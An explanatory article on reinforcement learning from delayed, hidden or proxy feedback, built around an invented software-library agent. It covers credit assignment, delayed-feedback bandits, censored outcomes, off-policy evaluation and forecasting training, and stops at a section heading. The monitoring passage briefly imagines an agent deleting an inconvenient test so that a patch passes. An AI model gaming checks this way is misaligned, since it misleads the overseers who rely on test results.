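# Learning Action Rules from Delayed, Hidden or Proxy Feedback

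## What makes late, hidden or indirect outcomes hard to learn from?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number that rates the result but does not tell it which action was correct. It gradually comes to favour actions that led to high numbers. Engineers have used this approach to build programs that play Go and backgammon, to steer stratospheric balloons and, in recent years, to train the large language models behind chat assistants and coding agents. Doctors and teachers learn in much the same way when they change a practice because of its results.

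Learning action rules works well when feedback comes soon after the action and measures the outcome we want, but often it does neither. A drug's effect on survival may take years to observe, but the doctor has to choose the next patient's drug this afternoon. A tutor wants pupils to still be able to do algebra next year, but has only this week's quiz to go by.

### The learning loop

The agent observes part of its situation and takes an action. The situation changes, and the agent may receive feedback. After one or more rounds, a training procedure changes the agent's *action rule*, which the technical literature calls a policy. The rule maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. In symbols, π(a | o) is the probability that an agent with rule π takes action a after observing o. For cases where a single observation leaves out something important,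 *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) lets the rule take the whole history of observations, actions and rewards as input.

A *trajectory* is the sequence of observations and actions in one complete attempt. The *horizon*, H, is the number of decisions in a trajectory, which is different from the calendar time before the result is known. A chess game in which the agent makes 40 moves has H = 40 whether it lasts a minute or is played by post over a year.

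The *reward* is the number that training tries to increase, and the *return* is the total reward over a trajectory:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H

Many formulations give less weight to later rewards by multiplying a reward that comes k decisions later by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 decisions away counts for less than one per cent of its original value. The discount depends on the number of decisions before the reward rather than the time elapsed.

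The *outcome* is the result that the designer or user cares about, whenever it appears and whether or not anyone measures it. The mathematics doesn't require the reward to agree with the outcome, so the designer has to choose a reward that tracks it and may choose badly.

Two further quantities connect the return to single actions. The *value* of a situation s, written V(s), is the expected return from that point on if the agent follows its current rule. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows the rule afterwards. The *advantage* of the action is the difference:

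A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose a chess program wins 60 per cent of its games from a certain position, and 70 per cent when it moves its knight from that position. With a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the knight move has an advantage of 0.1. Many training methods raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lower the probability of the rest. But the agent has to estimate these numbers from the returns of past trajectories, and the estimate can go wrong in several ways.

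### Four difficulties, each of which can occur alone

Researchers often speak of sparse or delayed feedback as if it were a single problem. At least four separate difficulties go under that name.

**The outcome arrives late.** A clinic gives each patient one of two single-dose treatments and records five years later whether the patient is alive. Delay is the only difficulty here, because the clinic makes one decision per patient, learns every patient's outcome, and measures survival, which is what it cares about. If it treats 200 patients a year, it will treat 1,000 before the first result arrives, choosing their treatments by a rule that no result has yet corrected.

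**One outcome follows many actions.** When a program plays a board game against a copy of itself, the game ends within a second, the result is clear, and winning is the whole aim. But the program gets only one result for its 40 moves, which doesn't show which moves mattered. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small decision tree in which the first action settles the outcome and later actions change nothing. One first action leads to a reward of 1 and the other to 0. If the agent starts by choosing between them at random, the starting point has a value of 0.5, the good first action has an advantage of 0.5, and every later action has an advantage of zero. But the same reward follows every action in a successful trajectory. A learner that credits them all also strengthens the irrelevant ones, and only averaging over many trajectories removes this error.

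When each action has only a small effect on the outcome, learning which actions help takes many trajectories. For an agent that succeeds half the time and picks each of two options equally often at some step, chance alone produces a typical difference of about 1/√n between the options' success rates after n trajectories. If the better option raises the success rate by one percentage point, the noise shrinks to the size of the effect only after about 10,000 trajectories.

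**Nobody observes the outcome.** A mail filter deletes a message without showing it to anyone. That single decision is immediately right or wrong, depending on whether the recipient wanted the message, but no one will ever find out which. The filter may delete a million more messages without learning whether it should have deleted any of them.

**A *proxy* is any measured quantity used in place of the outcome.** Suppose an online shop wants sales but trains the program that chooses between two headlines on clicks, because clicks are more plentiful. Per hundred visitors, one headline brings ten clicks and one sale, and the other brings six clicks and three sales. The program will settle on the first headline, which sells less. The error comes from training on clicks, since the shop's accounts show each sale within a minute and each sale follows from a single choice of headline.

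These problems need different remedies. The clinic has to wait, and the game-playing program needs more games or a better way to divide the credit. None of these would help the mail filter, whose owner has to open a sample of the deleted mail. For the shop, more click data will only reinforce its program's choice of the wrong headline. In practice the difficulties tend to occur together, and one often leads to another, since designers usually choose a proxy because the outcome is late or hidden.

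### The software library

The same invented example illustrates all four difficulties. An agent built on a language model maintains a software library that other programs use to handle dates and times. Contributors propose code changes, called patches, and the agent decides which to merge. The tests finish tonight, but the outcome that matters is whether users suffer failures in the next six months.

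Suppose the agent decides on 200 patches a month, and each month's decisions form one trajectory with H = 200. In November it merges a patch that makes the library faster. The library used to look up the computer's offset from Greenwich time whenever a program asked for the local time, but now it looks up the offset when the program starts and stores it. This does no harm, because another part of the library refreshes the stored offset every hour. In December the agent merges a second patch, which removes the hourly refresh as unnecessary. Both patches pass all tests. When the clocks go forward at the end of March, the library's local time is an hour wrong on every server that has been running since the winter.

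The case has all four difficulties. The outcome is late, and by the end of March the agent has made several hundred further decisions with no hint of the fault. Many actions precede the outcome, and the harm required two of them, from different trajectories, so inspecting the November patch alone would not explain it. Part of the outcome stays hidden, since some users will miss an appointment and blame their calendar, while others will quietly switch to a different library. Nobody will learn how the patches the agent rejected would have performed. The test results the agent gets tonight are a proxy.

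The project may have other sources of early judgement, each based on different evidence. A human reviewer can read the patches. A *monitor*, a person, program or model that observes an agent's behaviour and flags what looks wrong, can watch the agent work.

| Source of judgement | When it comes | What it rests on | The clock fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Tonight | Inputs and expected results that somebody wrote beforehand | No sign of it: each test runs for seconds, in one season |
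| Reviewer | Within days | The code of the patch and the contributor's explanation | Detectable, if the reviewer remembers the November patch and thinks of servers that run for months |
| Monitor | While the agent works | The agent's commands, file changes and any reasoning it writes down | No sign of it: the agent followed the project's procedure |

A monitor would be more useful against a different kind of failure, such as the agent deleting an inconvenient test to get a patch through. The test results would then look perfect, but the record of the agent's commands would show the deletion. Still, none of these judgements is based on what happens to users between now and the spring.

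From here on, a learned rule is *reliable* if it does well on the outcome in new cases, and not only on the measure used in training. For the library, that means few user failures from patches the agent didn't train on. A rule can fall short in two ways. It may have learned peculiarities of the training patches and so pass fewer tests on new ones. Or it may pass tests just as often on new patches, while those patches still break users' servers. Running the tests on patches held back from training would reveal only the first problem. Doing "well" also needs a standard of comparison, and for the library an obvious one is the failure rate under the human maintainers whom the agent replaced.

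### From Minsky's question to language-model agents

*Credit assignment* means working out how much each action contributed to an outcome. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave the classic statement of the problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). He observed that a game of chess has a definite criterion of success, but each win or loss follows from a vast number of internal decisions, and a learning machine needs some way to divide the credit among them. One option, in a task with a million decisions, is to give each a millionth of the credit. He thought this works only if the decisions are sufficiently independent of one another, and that machines whose decisions are that independent have correspondingly weak problem-solving ability. The two patches to the date library don't meet this condition, because the harm of each depended on the other.

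R. M. Friedberg built a system that generated random programs of 64 instructions, ran them, and used each success or failure to strengthen or weaken individual instructions at their positions in the program. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky attributed this discouraging result to credit assignment. A program works because groups of instructions act together, but the system rewarded instructions one by one. He advised defining success locally, by rewarding partial goals, and training machines on a graded sequence of problems. He also quoted Allen Newell, who doubted that "win, lose or draw" provides enough information for a machine to learn from whole games in any practicable time.

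Research on learning by trial and error declined during the 1960s and 1970s. One task that researchers kept working on was balancing a pole on a moving cart, which Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers set up in 1968 so that the only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart ran off the end of its track. In 1983 Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson tackled it with two linked components. One held the action rule, and the other used the rare failure signals to learn a moment-to-moment evaluation of how things were going, which the action rule could learn from between failures. Sutton studied this design systematically in his doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), whose title gave Minsky's question its current name. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) explained that conventional methods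 compare a prediction with the actual outcome, while Sutton's approach compares each prediction with the next one and so can begin to learn before the outcome is known. Chris Watkins then introduced Q-learning, a procedure for estimating Q(s, a) from experience, in his Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989).

Sixty years after Minsky, researchers still had not agreed on how to measure credit. Pignatelli and colleagues found that most studies use a similar intuitive idea of credit but define it differently. The advantage, one of many candidate measures, is comparatively easy to learn because it summarises which returns tended to follow which actions. Measures of what an action caused would be more reliable when circumstances change, but they are much harder to obtain from experience.

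Trajectories have meanwhile grown longer with language models. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, traces three stages. From 2022, developers trained chat models on single responses of roughly 500 tokens (word fragments), and a *reward model*, itself trained on human or machine judgements, rated each response. The next models reasoned at length before answering. One of them, DeepSeek-R1 (2025), averaged about 23,000 tokens on problems from a mathematics competition, and its training reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. In the third stage, agents browse, use tools and write software over 10 to more than 100 rounds of action and response. In one set-up for repairing real software projects, they averaged 64 rounds and 131,000 tokens. Some widely used training methods still give every token in a trajectory the same advantage, so a wrong command in the third round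 gets the same penalty as the dozens of sound commands after it.

Length is one obstacle, but Zhang also proves that a record of text, actions and results may not show even whether an action helped or harmed. Imagine a log of an experienced maintainer's choices between two versions of a patch, A and B. Users are split evenly between two kinds of server. She knows from private correspondence which kind each affected user runs, and she always picks a version that works. The log shows her choices and that they all succeeded, but not the kind of server. It fits two different cases. In the first, B works everywhere and A fails on half of the servers, so choosing B over A raises the success rate by 50 percentage points. In the second, A works everywhere and B fails on the other half, so choosing B over A lowers the success rate by 50 points. Because both cases produce the same log, no method of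 analysis can tell them apart from the log alone, however many entries it has.

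## What does waiting cost, and can recorded history replace it?

To isolate the effect of delay, suppose every outcome arrives and can be matched to its decision. In a simplified version of the software library, the agent makes one merge decision a day, no patch affects any other, and the project learns exactly 26 weeks after each merge whether that patch caused a failure. The agent has already made 182 decisions when the first result arrives. After that, one result arrives each day, always about a decision made 26 weeks earlier.

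Suppose the agent can check patches either by running them on simulated servers or by having a second model review the code. Ten per cent of the patches that pass the first check later cause a failure, compared with 20 per cent of those that pass the second. The agent doesn't have these failure rates, so it alternates between the checks. In the first 26 weeks it uses the worse check 91 times, which causes about nine extra failures. This loss is its *regret*, the return an agent loses by having to learn the best rule instead of following it from the start.

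### When delay adds and when it multiplies

Theorists study such choices as *bandit problems*, named after the slot machine. A learner repeatedly picks one of K actions and sees only that action's reward, and no choice changes the situation in which the next is made. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) showed that late rewards raise the guaranteed limit on regret by an amount that depends on the environment.

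In a *stochastic* environment, each action's rewards come from a fixed distribution, independently from round to round. Delay then adds a term to the regret:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σᵢ Δᵢ Gᵢ

Here Δᵢ is how far the average reward of action i falls below that of the best action, and Gᵢ is the largest number of results for action i that are outstanding at once (on average, if the delays vary). For the library, the gap is 0.1 and the number outstanding never exceeds 182, so waiting adds at most about 18 failures, however long the project runs.

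The reason is that results for the same action are interchangeable. Joulani and colleagues take any learning method designed for immediate feedback and keep a queue of results for each action. When the method selects the simulated servers, it gets the next result in that queue, whichever patch the result came from. If the queue is empty, the agent keeps using the simulated servers on real patches until a result arrives. The method runs as though there were no delay, and the only waste is the extra trials made while a queue was empty.

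In an *adversarial* environment, the guarantee has to hold for any sequence of rewards, including one that an opponent chose to do the most harm. A result from June may not help with a decision in December, so the queue is useless. Joulani and colleagues run separate copies of the learner, each of which waits for its own result before deciding again. The library needs 182 copies, and in ten years each makes 20 decisions without learning from the others. If one learner's regret after n rounds is at most f(n), the regret of m copies is at most m × f(n/m). For many methods f grows with the square root of n, so the bound is √m times what it would be without delay, or 13.5 times for the library.

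A better method can't always avoid this multiplication. For example, rewards might change only once every 182 rounds, so that each result arrives just as it stops applying. Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich used this kind of sequence in 2002 to show that the multiplication is unavoidable when the learner sees what every action would have earned. Joulani and colleagues believed the same was true for bandits, where the learner sees only the reward of the action it took, but they had no proof.

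*Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) later gave a better bound for bandits. With K actions, the best achievable adversarial regret over T rounds is roughly √(KT) + √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. Delay is again an added term, but this one grows as the project goes on. With a delay of 182 rounds and two actions, the new bound is about 15√T and the old one about 19√T, leaving out constants. With 100 actions they are about 23√T and 135√T. In the stochastic case, the same algorithm reduces the regret added by delay to roughly the number of outstanding results times the average gap. For the library that is nine failures, the same as the alternating agent's loss while it waits.

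### More trials at once, and a world that moves

A learner can get more results per month, without shortening the wait for each one, by running trials in parallel. Detecting the difference between failure rates of 10 and 20 per cent takes about 400 trials by a standard calculation (80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level). A project that makes one decision a day needs 400 days to make them all and another 26 weeks to get the last result, or 19 months in all. If 400 similar libraries each try one patch on the same day, all the results are in after 26 weeks.

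Parallel trials don't help when each new procedure has to build on the results of the last. A project working this way can complete only 20 rounds in ten years. Trials that run at the same time also miss the same events. If all 400 run from April to September, none includes the spring clock change, so even 400 clean results provide no evidence about its effects.

Results also go stale, because a result that arrives today is about a patch merged six months ago for the servers that users ran then. If the better of the two checks changes every two years, the agent keeps using the wrong one for at least six months after each change. If it changes every six months, an agent that relies on its latest results is always wrong. Giving less weight to old results helps the agent notice a change sooner, but leaves it with fewer results to average, so it picks the wrong check by chance more often.

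### "No failure yet"

In the tidy library, every case is settled on a known date, but in a real project failures come in gradually. After a month without complaints, a patch may be sound or may have a fault that nobody has run into. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. The queueing argument assumes that the delay has nothing to do with the outcome, but here a harmless patch never produces an event to record.

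Online advertisers have worked on this problem because they want to know which clicks lead to purchases, which they call conversions. The delay between click and conversion ranges from a few milliseconds to months, according to *Display advertising* (2017). In data described in *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017), about 13 per cent of conversions came from advertisements more than two weeks old. A system that counts every click as a failure until a purchase follows will underrate all advertisements, especially the newest. For the library, the bias is the opposite, and the agent's most recently adopted procedure looks safest.

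Olivier Chapelle proposed a correction in 2014, which *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) describes. It has two parts, a model of whether a conversion will ever happen and a model of how long it takes if it does. Applied to patches, let p be the chance that a patch has a fault that will eventually cause a failure, and let S(e) be the chance that such a failure takes longer than e days to appear. Then

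P(quiet after e days) = (1 − p) + p × S(e)

The first term covers sound patches and the second covers faulty ones that haven't failed yet. Chapelle assumed that delays follow an exponential distribution, S(e) = exp(−e/m), where m is the average delay. Suppose that 20 per cent of patches are faulty and that failures take 60 days on average. After 30 days only 8 per cent of patches have failed, so an agent that treats the rest as sound underestimates the fault rate by more than half. Of every 100 patches, 92 are still quiet and 12 of those are faulty, so a patch that has been quiet for 30 days has a 13 per cent chance of being faulty. After 182 quiet days, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. Because p and m are not known beforehand, the method estimates them by finding the values that make the whole record of failures and silences most probable. It then keeps the part of the model that predicts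 whether a patch is faulty and discards the model of delay.

The weak point is the assumption that delays follow an exponential distribution, which means that a faulty patch that hasn't yet failed is equally likely to fail on any day. The clock fault can't appear before the end of March. After 120 quiet days, just before every long-running server goes wrong, the model would put the chance of a fault at 3 per cent. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) drops the exponential assumption and predicts conversions better on a real dataset. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) divides delays into daily bins and predicts the bin from features of the user, the item and the context. These models could learn about clock faults from records that cover several springs, but a project in its first winter has no such records.

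### How people cope with delay

Managers face the same problem without formulas. In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, Rahmandad and Gary (2020) ran two behavioural experiments with a simulated service firm. They examined the combined effect of uncertainty about results and the delay between adopting a strategy and seeing its full effects. Delay impaired learning, and where several strategies were workable, it could lead participants to settle on an inefficient one. Censoring may be part of the explanation, since a strategy that produces results slowly looks like a failure when judged early.

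Practice doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, participants managed a new product in a simulated market several times, while the experimenters varied the strength of the market's feedback effects. Participants did poorly compared with what was possible, and much worse when the feedback was complex, even after they had gained experience with the task. The task combined delays with side effects and nonlinear responses, so the experiment can't show how much the delays alone hurt performance.

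### Paying now and correcting later

A learner can avoid waiting by giving each decision an estimated reward immediately and revising it as evidence comes in. If a sound patch is worth 1 and a faulty one 0, the censoring formula gives a new patch a reward of 0.80. The reward rises to 0.87 after 30 days without a failure and to 0.99 after 182 days. If the patch causes a failure on day 40, the reward drops to 0. This resembles Sutton's method of correcting each prediction using the next one, applied to calendar time.

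The first guess is useful only if it differs between patches. If every patch starts at 0.80, every action has an advantage of zero and the agent learns nothing that night. The scheme therefore depends on early signs that predict late outcomes. Revision also requires the project to store each trajectory, because by day 40 the agent has already trained on the reward of 0.80 and now needs a correction of −0.80 for a decision made by an earlier version of its rule. An agent whose rewards keep changing for six months will learn to act for effects six months away, even if each of its tasks takes an hour. That makes it a better maintainer, but it would also make an agent with bad aims more dangerous.

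Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a training system that stores trajectories in this way but waits for the real outcome and gives no provisional reward. At eight each evening, language-model agents receive 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall in a certain range. Each agent makes four attempts at every question, searching the web before it gives a probability. The system saves the attempts, and at half past eight the next evening it looks up the answers, attaches rewards to the attempts and trains the agent on them. Han and colleagues trained three small open models for eight days and tested all the saved versions on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose from day to day, and the stated probabilities came closer to the actual frequencies.

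The system learned from real outcomes after a delay of one day, but over five days of observation, an average of 35.65 per cent of questions had no answer when it checked. Some websites published late, and some events were postponed or cancelled. Han and colleagues discarded those questions, which is harmless only if questions that resolve late resemble those that resolve on time. The losses could be much greater with outcomes that take six months.

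### Testing a new rule on old logs

Many projects already have years of recorded decisions with known outcomes. Under the right conditions, a method called *importance weighting* can use these records to determine exactly how a new action rule would have done. Judging one rule from another rule's records is called *off-policy evaluation*.

Write b for the old rule that produced the log and π for the new one. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor: the chance that the environment produces each observation, and the chance that the rule takes each action. The environment's factors are the same under both rules, so they cancel when we divide one probability by the other:

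w = P(trajectory under π) / P(trajectory under b) = [π(a₁ | o₁) / b(a₁ | o₁)] × … × [π(a_H | o_H) / b(a_H | o_H)]

The expected return of the new rule is the sum, over all possible trajectories, of the probability under π times the return. That is the same as the sum of the probability under b times w times the return, and the log is a sample from b. So we multiply each logged return by its weight and take the average:

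estimated return of π = (w₁G₁ + … + w_nG_n) / n

The estimate doesn't require a model of the environment and is correct on average, but its variance can be high. Suppose the old rule chose between two actions by tossing a coin, each trajectory has ten steps, and the new rule always picks the same action in a given situation. A logged trajectory that agrees with the new rule at every step has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and all others have a weight of zero. In a log of 10,000 trajectories, about ten agree, and the estimate depends entirely on their outcomes. If the new rule succeeds half the time, the estimate has a typical error of 0.23, about the same as an estimate from five live trials.

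Modest changes to a rule need much less logged data to evaluate. If the new rule picks one of two actions with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, each step multiplies a trajectory's weight by 1.2 or 0.8. Over ten steps, 10,000 logged trajectories are worth roughly 6,800 live ones. If each trajectory instead covers the 200 decisions in a month at the library, 10,000 logged trajectories are worth about four live ones.

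The method also fails where the old rule never took an action, because it then has to divide by zero and the log has no record of what would have happened. If the maintainers always rejected patches from new contributors, no weighting of their decisions can show how those patches would have performed. An agent can prevent this gap by planning ahead. Schlisselberg and colleagues' algorithm keeps trying actions that look inferior, with a small and usually shrinking probability, because it would otherwise never detect that one of them had become the best.

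Two more conditions are easy to overlook. First, the log must contain the probability of each choice and everything the choice depended on. Zhang's maintainer did not meet this condition because she left her private correspondence out of the log. Second, the environment must still behave as it did when the log was made. Weighting corrects for a change of rule, but a log from before the servers moved to a new operating system still describes the old one, however we weight it.

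The same tool can help with censoring. In the advertising problem, recent data contain too few conversions because some have not happened yet. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) weights the training examples to correct for the missing conversions. Its method beat the existing one on both recorded data and live traffic.

### Training on questions with known answers

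A language model can practise forecasting on past events because a forecast doesn't change the event it predicts. The trainer picks a date, shows the model only what was known then, and asks about something that happened later. The outcome is already recorded, so the trainer can score the answer and reward the model at once instead of waiting years.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date while the question was open, gave the model news headlines from before that date, and asked for a probability. The reward was the negative of the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster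 has a Brier score of 0, and one that always answers 50 per cent has a score of 0.25. For their best model, they added 100,000 machine-generated questions and took the median of seven forecasts per question.

In a follow-up, *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 5,120 questions generated from news reports. They used a different reward, but honest probabilities still earned the most on average. A second model read later news to determine the outcomes. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

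| Test questions | Before training | After training | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,265 from Polymarket (2025) | 0.215 | 0.190 | OpenAI's o1: 0.202; market prices: 0.151 |
| 293 from the forecasting site Metaculus (2026) | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger: 0.211 |
| 500 generated from news (2026) | 0.243 | 0.198 | Qwen3-235B: 0.226 |

Training clearly helped, but the untrained 32-billion-parameter model was hardly better than always forecasting 50 per cent, and the Polymarket crowd still forecast far better than every model in the 2025 comparison. Some early runs also went wrong because of GRPO, a standard training method that compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. This division penalises a disastrous forecast little more than a slightly poor one, which removes the penalty that should discourage overconfidence.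 After training with the division, 39.3 per cent of forecasts were below 10 or above 90 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent without the division.

The main worry is that the model may have had the answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found several ways the answers can leak. Sometimes a forecaster can work out the answer from the date of grading. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows the question is being graded in 2025 can tell that the answer is no, because a "yes" could not be confirmed until 2026. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published test set had this kind of flaw, as did at least 10 per cent in another. Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different bias, since newspapers mostly report things that happened. Even weak classifiers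 got more than 80 per cent right on one such set.

Search engines also leak information about later events, because they rank old pages by what matters today. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018, the results gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. Records also change. In 2002, Enron restated its earnings for 1998–2001, and many databases no longer hold the original figures.

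Information about later events is harder to remove from the model itself. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) studies models that forecast the economy from central-bank statements. A model trained on later commentary doesn't need to infer from a 2021 statement that inflation is about to rise, because it can recall the rise from its training data. One test is to give the model only a date and ask what happened next. A correct answer suggests that the model is recalling the outcome. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) likewise warns that hiding later documents doesn't remove what is already in a model's weights.

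Both Turtel teams took precautions against leaks. The 2025 team tested only on forecasts dated after the last training question had resolved, and used another model to find and remove questions whose headlines gave away later events. The 2026 team used only events from after the model's stated knowledge cutoff. Paleka and colleagues caution that such cutoffs are unreliable and suggest a margin of a few months, but admit they can't prove that leaks have inflated any published result. FutureWorld avoids the problem by using questions about events that haven't happened yet, which means waiting for the outcomes.

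Training can also leak answers, because a model trained on who won an election can easily answer a question later in training about who will win that party's primary. The 2025 team therefore showed each question once, in date order, and reported that repeated passes led to severe over-fitting. Paleka and colleagues point out that date order trains the model for short-range forecasting, because it has always seen events up to the day before. A library that needs warnings 26 weeks ahead would want training in long-range forecasting instead. Thousands of past questions may also depend on the same election or pandemic, so a model can do well by guessing that one event correctly.

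### Predicting a failure and preventing one

Suppose that all these problems have gone away, and a model predicts patch failures perfectly well from past records. The agent still can't read off what to do. Imagine that the library sends most of its risky patches to a senior reviewer, with these results:

| | Senior review: patches | Failures | Other review: patches | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
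| Risky patches | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Plain patches | 100 | 2 (2%) | 900 | 36 (4%) |
| All patches | 900 | 162 (18%) | 1,100 | 96 (9%) |

A forecaster that knows only who reviewed a patch should predict an 18 per cent chance of failure after senior review and a 9 per cent chance otherwise. Those forecasts are accurate and would score well. But an agent that used them to choose a reviewer would avoid the senior one, even though senior review lowers the failure rate for both kinds of patch.

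Importance weighting gives the right answer if the log records which patches were risky. Risky patches had an 80 per cent chance of senior review, so each of their 160 failures under senior review counts 1.25 times. Plain patches had a 10 per cent chance, so each of their two failures counts ten times. The total would be 220 failures, or 11 per cent, if the senior reviewer had taken all 2,000 patches. The same calculation for the other reviewers gives 340, or 17 per cent.

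Forecasting systems learn the effects of some actions, but those actions affect only the forecast. The agents in FutureWorld, for example, try different searches on the same question, so training can strengthen the searches that lead to better forecasts. Turtel and colleagues chose events whose outcomes are independent of the model, which allows them to replay the past. A merge decision changes the outcome, and the record contains only the result of the choice that was made. If nobody recorded which patches were risky, the project can assign reviewers to some new patches by coin flip, which makes the two groups of patches comparable, but it will then have to wait 26 weeks for the results.

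## How is one late outcome divided among many actions?

When the outcome arrives, the agent has a single number for the whole trajectory, but training needs a separate number for each action so that it can make some actions more probable and others less.

### Giving every action the whole return

The simplest method, REINFORCE, gives each action the full return of its trajectory. After each trajectory it changes the parameters θ of the action rule by

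Δθ = α × G × [∇log π(a₁ | o₁) + … + ∇log π(a_H | o_H)]

Here α is a small step size, and ∇log π(a | o) is the direction that makes action a more probable after observation o. A return of 1 reinforces every action the agent took, and a return of 0 changes nothing.

The method is unbiased because its average update over many trajectories points in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. Individual updates are noisy because irrelevant actions in a trajectory also receive credit for the outcome, and that credit averages out only over many trajectories.

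Subtracting a *baseline* from the return removes some of the noise. If every return is either 100 or 101, REINFORCE strengthens every action by about the same large amount, and the one-point difference is hard to detect. With a baseline of 100.5, the returns become −0.5 and +0.5. The subtraction adds no bias as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action, because the action probabilities at each step always sum to one, so strengthening every action in proportion to how often the agent takes it has no effect on average.

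Trajectories with more actions tend to be noisier, even with a good baseline. Zhang points out that length alone doesn't determine the noise, which also depends on the baseline and on how the changes at different steps are related.

### Comparing each prediction with the next

*Temporal-difference learning*, the method that Sutton analysed in 1988, uses estimates of value to judge actions before the outcome is known. When an action leads from situation s to situation s′ and earns reward r, the learner computes

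δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

It then adds αδ to its estimate V(s). The same δ can serve as the credit for the action. If the values are correct, the average of δ over everything the environment might do next equals the action's advantage.

Suppose an agent takes three actions to try to fix a bug, and the attempt fails. Any reward comes only at the end, with no discounting.

| Action | Estimated success before | Estimated success after | Credit |
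|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| Two | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| Three | 0.20 | 0 (the attempt failed) | −0.20 |

The credits sum to −0.50, which is the outcome minus the first estimate, because the intermediate estimates cancel however many actions there are. REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.50 would have given −0.50 to each action, including the first, which improved the agent's prospects.

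The credit an action receives in one trajectory still partly reflects luck. If action two was a web search and the search engine timed out, the drop from 0.70 to 0.20 may have had little to do with the choice to search. Such accidents average out over many trajectories.

An error in one estimate distorts the credit given to two actions. If the true chance of success after action one was 0.30, the correct credits would have been −0.20, −0.10 and −0.20. The wrong estimate made a harmful action look helpful and moved the blame to the next action. The two errors cancel in the total, which is −0.50 in both cases, so checking the sum wouldn't reveal the mistake.

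Learning the values also takes time. If all estimates start at zero, the first success changes only the estimate for the last situation before it. The next trajectory through the same situations also changes the estimate for the situation before that, and so on. In a task with 200 decisions, the first decision gets no credit until about the 200th such trajectory.

### Between one step and the whole trajectory

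*Eligibility traces* spread the news faster. The learner attaches a marker to each situation it visits and shrinks all the markers by a factor γλ at every later step, where λ is between 0 and 1. When a prediction turns out to be wrong, the learner corrects all recent estimates in proportion to their markers. *Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) applies the same idea to the credit for actions:

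credit for action t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 0, only the immediate change in the estimate counts. With λ = 1, the credit is the rest of the return minus the estimate before the action, as in REINFORCE with a baseline. For the failed repair, the credits are:

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action one | +0.20 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Action two | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.70 |
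| Action three | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

A higher λ protects against wrong estimates. With λ = 1, the faulty 0.70 does not affect the credit for action one. It is used only as a baseline for action two, where it adds noise but no bias. But every chance event later in the trajectory then affects the credit for action one.

The discount factor γ appears in the same formula, but setting it below 1 changes which actions are best, whereas setting λ below 1 changes how the learner estimates an action's value. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 after 100 decisions is worth 0.37 now and a reward of 2 after 200 decisions is worth 0.27, so a perfectly trained agent would choose the smaller reward. In the software library, where a month has 200 decisions, a penalty at the end of the month would count about seven times as much against the last decision as against the first, although either could have caused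 the failure. Removing the discount fixes this distortion but makes the returns noisier.

For language-model agents, the estimates usually come from a *critic*, a second network trained alongside the action rule. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested critics trained with PPO, a standard method that uses GAE. Their agents did household tasks described in text (the ALFWorld benchmark) and bought products in a simulated online shop (WebShop). The researchers sampled several actions from the same point in a trajectory and, after each one, continued the task to the end several times. They then checked whether the critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as the results of these runs. For the third of decisions farthest from the end, the two rankings agreed little more often than chance. Some of the disagreement may come from the runs, since a few runs can't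 reliably rank actions that differ only slightly. But the critics were also worse at predicting returns from early in a trajectory than from later on, which suggests that noise in the runs doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

### Moving the reward to where it was earned

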